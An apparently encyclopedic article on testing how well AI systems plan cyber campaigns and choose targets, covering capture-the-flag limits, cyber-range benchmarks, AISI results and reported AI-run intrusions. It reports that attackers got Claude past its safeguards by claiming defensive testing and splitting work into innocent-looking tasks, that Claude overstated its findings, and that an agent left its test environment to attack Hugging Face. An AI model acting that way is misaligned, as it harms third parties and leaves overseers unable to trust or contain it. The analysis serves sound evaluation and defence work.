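# Testing how well AI systems plan cyber campaigns and choose targets

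## What campaign planning and target choice mean in a cyber test

Tests of campaign planning and target choice measure how well an AI system makes the decisions that come before and between the technical steps of a cyberattack. Most AI cyberattack tests give the system a target and measure whether it can break in. A real attacker also has to decide which organizations are worth the effort, which to try first, how to get in, and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. A *campaign plan* is an ordered set of choices about targets, routes, resources and fallbacks, made in pursuit of a stated objective. *Target prioritization* is the narrower task of deciding which of several possible targets deserve limited effort, and in what order.

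Cyber tests rarely test a model alone. A *model* (here always a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude) only reads and produces text. To attack anything, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and, where several copies of the model work together, divides the work among them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of accounts the company had banned, calls this software scaffolding. A model in a harness that lets it act, see the result and act again is an *agent*. Models process text in fragments of words called tokens, and a *token budget* caps how much text a model may process in a run. Prioritizing matters under a budget because tokens used on a dead end can't be used elsewhere. Without a cap, an agent could try every way into every target, and prioritizing would hardly matter.

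### An invented intrusion

A group has three weeks, until bidding closes, to find out what price a construction company will bid for a large bridge. The company has the figure, and the engineering consultancy that checked its design and the law firm that read the contract may have it too.

| Stage | What someone chooses | What someone executes |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The price is what matters, and it is worthless after three weeks | Nothing yet |
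| Reconnaissance (learning about targets from outside) | Which of the three firms to study, for how long, and which to attack first | Listing the systems that each firm exposes to the internet |
| Foothold (initial access to one machine) | Which way in to try, and how many failures to accept before trying another | Getting into the machine |
| Lateral movement (from that machine to others in the same network) | Which machine brings the price closer, and which would give the intruder away | Entering the next machine and looking around |
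| Goal | Which files to take, and whether to stop there | Copying the files out |

Giving up has no row of its own because it can come at any stage.

Suppose the group attacks the consultancy first because it has the weakest defenses, and every technical step works. Two weeks later, the group discovers that the consultancy only ever saw drawings. The campaign has failed because of a decision somebody made during reconnaissance. Or suppose the group correctly picks the law firm but takes the wrong route, setting off an alarm at the mail server when the document archive was one quiet step away.

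Choosing targets, planning a route to a chosen target, and carrying out the steps are three skills, and an AI system can be good at one and bad at another. The first two overlap once an intruder is inside a network, because someone must also choose which machines to target. Whoever chose the organization may not be the one who chose the machines, and this difference matters in real cases.

### What a capture-the-flag task leaves out

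A *capture-the-flag task* is a security exercise with a given target and a hidden string, the flag, that proves success. Such tasks come from the training of human security professionals and make up much of the material researchers use to test AI. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on AI attack tools, which used 18 test setups in total. Sixteen of the setups gave the agent a single machine as its target, through a direct connection or by its network address. One of these 16 included a whole test network, but Happe and Cito did not count it as a network test because each task pointed at one machine. Every paper scored success as yes or no, and only six also looked at the intermediate steps.

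Unlike the bridge example, a capture-the-flag task fixes the objective (find the flag) and the target (this machine) before the agent starts. The agent also knows that a way in exists, which it would not know about a real target. It therefore rarely has good reason to leave, so the task mostly removes the decision to give up as well. The agent is left mainly with execution, though harder tasks do require some small-scale route planning, since a solver may have to chain several weaknesses together and decide which suspicion to test first. Happe and Cito doubt that these tasks fully represent real penetration testing (authorized break-ins that look for weaknesses), though they also cite research in which people applied what they had learned from such exercises to real assignments. That people learn from an exercise is a weaker claim than that an AI's score on it predicts how the AI would perform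 in a campaign.

*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that builds tests of this kind, shows that models can be much better at execution than at strategy. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, the best scores rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. On Irregular's own hardest private tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and roughly 60 percent by late fall. Yet the company rated the same generation of models as weak strategists. They usually produced correct commands and read logs well, but they struggled to keep track of the network, stick to the goal over thousands of steps, and change course when an attack path was blocked. Irregular keeps its test environments private, so outsiders can't check its findings on either execution or strategy. The findings also cover models from late 2025, which newer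 ones have since replaced, and Irregular already saw the gap between execution and strategy beginning to narrow.

### Who chose the targets in GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to the Chinese state, labeling the group behind it GTG-1002. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms.

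According to Irregular, humans in this case kept responsibility for targeting, verification and key decisions. Anthropic's report supports this for the choice of which organizations to target. Operators began each campaign by entering a target, and Anthropic describes the AI as having "minimal direct involvement" in that phase. Humans also approved the step from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final selection of data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

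The summary needs correcting for what happened inside the networks, where, according to the report, Claude did "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure". Claude identified databases and other high-value systems, worked out which credentials opened which services, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Humans thus chose which organizations to target and could veto escalation, while Claude made many of the choices among machines and planned much of the route.

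Anthropic estimated in the report that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it based this figure on the tempo and volume of requests, which measure activity rather than how much of the planning the AI did. The harness also did some of the planning. It tracked the state of each attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent in isolation. The same model might have planned worse in a simpler harness. Claude also frequently overstated its findings, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. This is a serious defect in a planner, because the next choice of target or route depends on what the last step achieved.

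### Cases since then

Most later operations that Anthropic has described divide the work the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that AI executed or orchestrated most of its cyber cases, while humans set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, is a partial exception. Its operators gave an automated reconnaissance loop a starting range drawn from the sectors they cared about, and each round's findings expanded the set of targets for the next.

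A fuller case of AI target choice comes from Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On May 7, 2026, a hacker gave an agent an initial task. Unit 42 recovered no later instructions from the operator, though there may have been some. The agent used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and an open-source harness. It first went after a software product with 84 installations visible on the internet. It found one vulnerable copy, failed to get in because of how the owner had configured it, and dismissed the whole product as too small to bother with. It then compared ten product families by number of installations, checked which published attack code was popular, and chose a workflow-automation product with 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, probed roughly 40 and found three with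 vulnerable versions. Unit 42 thinks the agent probably narrowed its targets this way to save computing costs, which would mean that a token budget influenced target choice outside the laboratory.

None of the agent's attacks succeeded. The chosen attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found no such form on the three systems or on more than 50 others. Unit 42 says the attacks failed narrowly, since weaker settings would have let them through. That is a fair warning to defenders, but it seems less impressive as evidence of skill in target choice. The agent read the popularity of the attack code as a sign of wide use. It had also just abandoned another product over much the same kind of problem, yet it returned to the attack's key requirement only after committing to this one. Meanwhile the same hacker, working by hand on other products, took data from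 three organizations and ran commands on 11 systems. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat research, says most AI attacks his team sees are not very successful.

Some have succeeded since, though their successes show more about route planning than about target choice. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, from October 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, working from instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The hacker had aimed them at e-commerce sites in four countries, so a human chose at least the category of target. The agents' own planning is clearer in the routes they took. When one company's main application showed no weakness, they searched for related systems, found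 a control panel and got in through that. A July 2026 attack on government systems in Taiwan looks similar. According to Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the agents switched tactics whenever they were blocked, and SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* adds that each of up to eight sub-agents had its own target or technique. Both accounts trace back to one security firm, Dream.

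Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent designed to find its own victims when given a general goal. The security firm Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy system that records intruders. The honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so the instructions are evidence of what the designers wanted, but not of what the agent can do.

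An AI has also picked a target that nobody intended. The New Indian Express' *When AI stopped waiting for instructions* recounts that during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, an agent left its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for information that would help it with the test. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* (2026) objects to talk of AI "going rogue" and points out that no model in that summer's incidents decided by itself to attack random targets. Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose its target while pursuing an objective that humans had given it.

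### Why the strategic skills matter for risk

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 and used 30 distinct attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27). They argue that GTG-1002 stood out because it used an agent to chain the techniques into one operation and decide along the way what to do next. MITRE ATT&CK, the database in which security analysts catalog attackers' techniques, has no entry for an AI's decision to change course. The score is limited evidence because it is Anthropic's own and measures how worrying a case looks rather than whether an attack would work. Their explanation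 also relies heavily on a single campaign.

In GTG-1002, humans still supplied an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the effort, mostly by making decisions. If an AI could make those decisions as well as they did, the number of campaigns a small team could run would depend much less on the team's attention.

The Reuters case suggests a limit to this. The hacker's campaign cost about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per successful break-in. At that price, a criminal who is willing to break into any online shop can attack many of them and has little need to choose well. Skill in choosing and planning probably adds most to the danger when an attacker wants one particular document, or when every failed attempt risks alerting the defenders.

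Several kinds of test are meant to measure campaign planning and target choice, but all are hampered by the lack of an agreed answer key for strategic choices. A multi-host cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines in which the agent must work out how to reach a goal several machines away. Adversary-emulation environments reproduce the documented behavior of a known attacker. Network simulators model machines and attack actions abstractly, without running real software. In a hidden-value task, the agent must divide limited effort among several possible targets without knowing at the start what each is worth. A wargame plays out a scenario move by move, and an adjudicator (a person, a rulebook or another AI) determines what each move achieves.

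## Why a strategic choice has no answer key

The evaluator of a capture-the-flag task hid the flag, so they can easily check the agent's answer. Researchers call an independently known correct answer *ground truth*, and strategic choices have none. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how to assess decisions in general, Helzner (2026) distinguishes two answer keys that an evaluator might try to use: what an informed judge would have chosen, and how each decision turned out. Helzner argues that the first is often impractical to obtain and that the second measures the wrong thing. Cyber campaigns add further difficulties to both.

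### Objectives, ties and defenders

A target's value depends on what the attacker wants. In the bridge example, the law firm may be the best target for a group that needs the bid price within three weeks. A gang that wants a ransom would probably prefer the construction company, which loses money every day its systems are down. Stating the objective settles most of this, but rarely all. "Find the price" doesn't specify how bad it would be to get caught or whether a rough estimate would be useful. As Helzner points out, an agent whose beliefs and values differ from those behind the answer key can be consistent and still disagree with it.

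Even evaluators who agree on the objective may find no single best plan. For example, a 20 percent chance at a document worth 10 points and a 40 percent chance at one worth 5 are both worth 2 points on average. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value and may pick either when two tie. There are many more ties between whole plans, because an attacker can often swap steps or routes without changing a plan's expected value. Graders using a key that listed only one of these plans would mark the others as mistakes.

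Nobody sees how the other option would have turned out. If the group attacks the consultancy and fails, it doesn't learn whether attacking the law firm would have gone better. Researchers often don't test the alternatives even when they could. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026) surveyed 23 papers on agents that build machine-learning systems and found none that systematically studied how other decisions would have changed the results. Those researchers could have rerun the work with a different choice, but an attacker can't return a real company to the state it was in before the attack.

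Defenders also respond to attacks and can anticipate them. After a failed attempt on the mail server, the company may reset its passwords and close a route that had been open, so the odds of the second attempt depend on the first. If everyone agreed on which server was the best target, its owner would guard it more closely and it might stop being the best. In many contests of this kind, game theory recommends choosing at random among several options with set probabilities, because a predictable attacker is easier to stop. No single choice is then correct, so an evaluator would have to look at many choices to see whether the agent mixes them well.

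### Which campaigns become known

The known campaigns by real attackers are a small and skewed sample, which limits what an evaluator can learn from them about which choices work. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3 percent of cyber incidents become public, with biases by revenue, industry and type of incident.

Security companies write much of the public record. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial firms. Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society groups. The researchers argue that firms publish mainly to win customers, and therefore favor unusual techniques and prominent victims. Politics also seems to affect what companies publish. *The rise of responsible behavior* (Yoffe, Matania and Sommer,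 2025) studied the years 2010 to 2022 and found that Western companies came to publish fewer and shallower reports on Western attackers.

Undetected campaigns are the worst gap in the evidence for a test of planning. Some probably stayed hidden because the attackers chose their targets and routes well. Even the espionage campaigns that are detected tend to be found late. In Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which covers investigations from 2025, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds. Both figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

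Campaigns that attackers abandoned early are also mostly missing, although they would be the best evidence on when to give up. Published accounts of AI systems searching for software bugs have a similar gap. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that most come from well-resourced organizations with reasons to report success, and that failed or abandoned efforts are much less likely to appear. MITRE ATT&CK covers only techniques that experts identified and reported, which *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) acknowledges as a limitation of its own data. For AI-run campaigns, someone must also recognize the AI's part, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists as one of six filters an AI incident must pass to reach a public database. An answer key built from known campaigns would therefore favor the habits of attackers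 who were noticed.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

A complete record wouldn't solve the problem either, because chance can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). They told people what the decision-maker knew, varied the result, and asked them to judge the decision or the person who made it.

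In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

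A second experiment, with 41 people, tested one explanation, that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. The results supported this for some decisions but not others, so it can't be the full explanation.

The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which left no room for hidden information. Forty people rated choices from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In other cases the man turned the gamble down, and the raters learned what it would have paid. They rated these choices about 5 points higher when the gamble would have paid less than he got. This suggests that revealing the result of the untaken option won't fix the problem of not knowing it, because a single result also depends on luck, which the judge can misread.

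The bias also affects predictions, which matters because a test of an AI system is usually meant to predict what the system will do later. In the fourth experiment, 29 people predicted how competent each physician would be in future, and they predicted more competence after good outcomes. In the fifth, 111 students were asked whether they would let another student choose gambles for them. The other student had drawn once from a deck with an unknown share of winning cards and once from an ordinary deck with even odds. A student who started with the unknown deck always switched to the ordinary one. Switching made sense after a loss, which suggested a bad deck, but less sense after a win. Yet among those who read about a win, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Among those who read about a loss, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

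Most of these samples were small, but the basic effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger than in the original study and appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

AI agents can make a related mistake when they write lessons for themselves. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave 11 models the record of a past run in which the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run, with both tools' full track records in view. These sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when they read an irrelevant note instead. Six of the models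 showed this effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any such effect was under 10 percentage points. Most of the effect arose where the record didn't specify whether failures were independent, in which case a recent failure is a fair reason for suspicion. The effect was smaller, but still present, where the record specified that failures were independent. In a campaign, an agent with this habit might drop a good route after one unlucky attempt.

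Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence of how good a decision was when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. That reason for using outcomes is weaker in an AI test, where the evaluator can usually read everything the agent saw during the run, though not everything the model learned in training.

A small calculation shows how far one outcome can mislead. Suppose an agent must choose between two targets. Option A offers a 30 percent chance of 10 points, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. Option B offers a 60 percent chance of 4 points, or 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A is the better choice for an attacker who wants the highest average score. Now suppose the evaluator tries each option once, independently, and judges the one that scores higher to be the better choice.

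| Option A | Option B | Probability | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (10 points) | Succeeds (4 points) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | A |
| Succeeds (10 points) | Fails (0 points) | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | A |
| Fails (0 points) | Succeeds (4 points) | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | B |
| Fails (0 points) | Fails (0 points) | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | Tie |

B scores higher 42 percent of the time, A scores higher 30 percent of the time, and they tie 28 percent of the time. Judging by one outcome therefore favors B, the worse choice. Repeating the trials corrects this slowly. A's total is higher about 88 percent of the time over 100 pairs of trials, and reaching 95 percent takes roughly 190 pairs. This assumes that every point is worth the same. An attacker who needs only 4 points to reach the objective should choose B, which scores at least 4 points twice as often as A.

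### What can stand in for a key

Evaluators have several partial substitutes, and each depends on an assumption that the test itself can't check.

An evaluator can decide in advance what each target is worth and score the agent's choices against those values. The evaluator can then calculate regret, which is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice the agent made. This method assumes that the assigned values reflect what a real attacker would want and that the agent has enough information to work them out.

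If the problem is small, a computer can find the best plan exactly by working backwards from the last decision. Suppose the agent attacks both A and B, one after the other, and a failed first attempt alerts the defenders and halves the chance of success on the second.

- Starting with A earns 3.0 points on average from A. B then adds 2.4 on average if A succeeded and 1.2 if it failed, for a total of 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 4.56.
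- Starting with B earns 2.4 + 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 4.8.

The agent should start with B, even though A is better when it can attack only one. If failures alerted nobody, both orders would earn 5.4 and either would be correct. The right answer therefore depends on how the evaluator thinks defenders behave. Relying on an exact solution means assuming that the model's defender behavior and odds are accurate, and that skill on a handful of machines carries over to networks too large to solve.

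When nobody can calculate the right answer, an evaluator can ask experts and use their agreement as the answer key. This assumes the experts know which choices work and don't all make the same mistake. Helzner considered building such a key for a study of insurance claims but decided he could not do so credibly, because it would be costly and would depend on which experts he asked. A looser version compares AI choices with human ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as human participants in four geopolitical simulations, run in graduate policy and business programs. A match shows that a model chooses as the participants did, but not whether those choices were wise.

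Replacing the experts with a panel of AI models doesn't remove the difficulty. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings. The combined rankings matched human preferences more reliably on tasks with clearly correct answers, such as mathematics, than on subjective ones. Consensus therefore seems to work best on tasks that an evaluator could more easily score without it.

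Historical outcomes have the advantage of coming from real attacks. An evaluator can give an agent what an attacker knew at the start of a past campaign and compare the agent's choice with what worked. This assumes that the campaign succeeded because of the attacker's choice rather than luck, that recorded campaigns resemble unrecorded ones, and that the model's training data did not include the outcome.

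An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck and estimate how rejected options would have turned out by simulating each choice many times and comparing the average results. If the simulator uses the wrong odds or an unrealistic defender, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error. When there are too few runs to tell which choice is better, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single score. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) proposes a method for agents whose decisions can only be checked through noisy experiments. The method weighs the statistical evidence that each decision was correct and calculates upper and lower bounds on the agent's overall quality.

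### Do planted values make a test objective?

Defenders of planted values say that these provide an answer key. The evaluator fixes the points before the run, every system faces the same ones, and anyone with the log can recompute the score, so no judge has to decide afterwards whether a plan was clever. It is also realistic for someone other than the AI system to supply the objective, since the human operators did so in most of the known AI campaigns.

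Critics reply that such a test only measures whether the system guesses the designer's preferences. Suppose a designer gives the law firm 10 points because law firms seem like places that keep secrets. An agent that picks the law firm on the same hunch scores well, while one that reasons carefully from the same facts might pick the construction company and lose points. The score is objective in that everyone who calculates it gets the same number, but it partly measures how closely the agent's choices match the designer's judgment. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI-graded evaluations as designers marking their own homework, and suggests, but does not test, an audit by someone who did not write the scoring rules.

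The critics are right about any test in which the targets' point values don't follow from what the agent can find out. Their case is weaker when the brief states the objective and the evidence determines the ranking. If the group needs the bid price and a document shows that the consultancy received only drawings, ranking the consultancy first is a mistake, whatever the designer prefers. A designer can check whether the ranking follows from the brief and the evidence by asking outsiders to rank the targets from the same material. If capable people can't recover the ranking, the point values probably express a preference. The designer can also keep the targets and change the objective, for example from the bid price to a ransom. An agent that reasons from the objective should then change its ranking, while one that relies on a fixed idea of a valuable target will tend to keep it.

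Helzner avoids relying on the designer's preferences by measuring how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, given the agent's own beliefs and values. His model has a sensitivity parameter, α, and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of α times its expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. With points as the measure of utility, an agent with α = 1 would choose A over B about 65 percent of the time. The method needs no answer key, but an agent with consistently mistaken beliefs about its targets could still score well. This is a serious gap in a test of campaign planning, because a group that confidently attacks the wrong firm fails even if its choice was consistent with its beliefs.

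## Multi-host cyber ranges

A multi-host cyber range partly solves the answer-key problem because a program can check whether an agent took over a machine. The network usually has at least one working route to the goal. The evaluator starts the agent at the edge of the network and records how far it gets. This shows whether the agent's plan worked, but how much it shows about the plan's quality depends largely on what the agent knew at the start and what consequences its mistakes had.

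### How designers build a range

An evaluator might turn the law firm from the bridge example into a range with a public website, a mail server, some staff computers and a document archive that holds the bid price. If every machine could connect to every other, the agent could go straight to the archive without planning a route. Designers therefore divide the network into *subnets*, groups of machines that can connect to each other freely, and allow only a few machines to connect to more than one subnet. To reach another subnet, an intruder must first take over one of these *pivot hosts*.

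The evaluator then plants weaknesses along an intended route, such as outdated software on the website and a password left in someone's mailbox. The remaining machines don't lead to the goal. A test of planning needs them to show whether an agent wastes effort on the wrong targets.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges of this kind, with 156 internal machines in total. Each range has 15 to 23 machines in three to seven subnets. Only 43 of the machines are on an intended route, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Some ranges also have honeypots, machines that run antivirus software, and machines that restart during the run, so an intruder who hasn't prepared a way back loses access. In selected ranges, a second AI agent plays the defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

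Six security experts took part in building that benchmark. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the work in *RangeFactory*. This is difficult because an intruder can't necessarily get from one vulnerable machine to the next. For example, the weakness in the law firm's website might only let an intruder read files, while the attack on the mail server requires running commands from the website's machine. Each attack works alone, but the second can't follow the first.

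RangeFactory deals with this in three stages:

1. AI agents attack each vulnerable program by itself and record what the attack required and what it made possible afterwards. This worked for 239 of 257 programs.
2. The system fits programs into network templates, and rejects any combination in which one attack doesn't provide what the next one needs. Of 23,789 proposed combinations, 1,840 remained.
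3. An agent with instructions for each separate attack tries to carry out the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,148 ranges in which it succeeded.

The third stage catches problems that would otherwise distort the scores. In a sample of 200 candidate ranges, 190 passed checks that the machines and connections worked, but the agents completed the attack in only 120. An evaluator who ran only those checks would have included 70 ranges that nobody had shown to be solvable, and would have counted failures on them against the tested agents. The filter also rejects some solvable ranges. When a different model retried 150 rejected ranges, it solved 12.

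The RangeBench benchmark consists of 1,148 ranges. It places each of 287 attack chains in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Every chain consists of three vulnerable machines in a line. The benchmark is therefore less varied than the figure of 1,148 suggests, but it allows a comparison that few other tests offer, between networks that have the same attack route but different numbers of irrelevant machines.

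### Proof of success and partial credit

Evaluators can't rely on the agent's account of what it achieved. Claude overstated its findings in GTG-1002, and an agent in a test might do the same. In AgentCyberRange, the agent must leave a marker file on each machine it compromises. If the task requires full control of the machine, the file must be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A program looks for these files and counts the compromised machines.

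RangeBench sets a private objective on each of three machines in a chain. A checker hidden from the agent verifies that it took the right action on each machine, in the right order. The agent knows the overall goal but not what the checker tests for, so it can't produce the expected evidence without carrying out the attack.

Each of these checks is a *milestone*, an intermediate state that earns partial credit. Milestones show where an attack stopped, but an average over them can mislead. Suppose one agent always takes the first two of three machines, while another takes all three in two-thirds of its runs and none in the rest. Both average two-thirds of the chain, but the first agent never reaches the goal. Partly for this reason, RangeBench reports the rate of complete attacks alongside average progress. Milestones also tend to count equally even when one takes minutes and another most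 of a day, and they only give credit for routes the designer foresaw. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may undercount valid alternatives.

The evaluator has to reset the network after each run so that the next agent can't use access the last one gained. The evaluator also has to distinguish a failed attack from a crashed server. Both benchmarks do this, but they treat refusals differently. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue for safety reasons, while Jiang and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures gives a low planning score to a model that could plan the attack but won't, while excluding them treats those runs as missing data.

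### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several rounds of results on a range called The Last Ones. AISI builds its ranges as sequential attack chains that begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. The Last Ones covers four subnets and about 20 machines, and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

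Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Much of the gap between the two averages comes from Mythos Preview's three complete attempts. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In most runs, then, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did. One or two hard steps in the middle could produce this pattern, though the averages alone aren't enough to confirm it.

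Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed at Cooling Tower, but milestones showed that it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore rightly declined to conclude from the failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

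By July, the best closed models were finishing The Last Ones in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 finished 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model in cyber tests, averaged 11.

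AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The range had no defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. Its designers had also deliberately included an attack route.

### Zero Energy and the missing route

AISI's Zero Energy range, whose results appeared in December 2026, has no planted attack route. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate work, management and research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The defenses include a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's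 hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that agents were told only their objective, to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows systems, and had to find their own route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault didn't cut short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

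This is much better evidence of route-finding than a finish on The Last Ones, because no designer had arranged the weaknesses into a path. According to Help Net Security, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and combine what they had learned on different systems, which none of AISI's earlier ranges had elicited. Some of this is planning, but much of it is also technical research, and a final score of 12 out of 12 doesn't separate the two. The score doesn't distinguish the two successful models either, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. That difference could reflect better planning or just faster tool-building.

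The route was also shorter than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will test an outside start and an inside start separately. Until then, the results provide little evidence of how the models would have chosen a way in.

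In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy has only the automated part, with no human or AI security team to investigate an alert and lock the intruder out. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the absence of defenders doesn't make the result reassuring.

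AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests and ran them without internet access. AISI had reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during an evaluation.

### After the first machine

RangeBench measures what happens once an agent has a foothold. Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt each at every range. In the version with the most information, Kimi K3 completed 55.7 percent of the attacks, GLM-5.2 41.2 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 36.2 percent and GPT-5.6-Luna 23.5 percent. Among runs that took the first machine, the share that failed to take the other two ranged from 24.5 percent for Kimi K3 to 47.0 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap".

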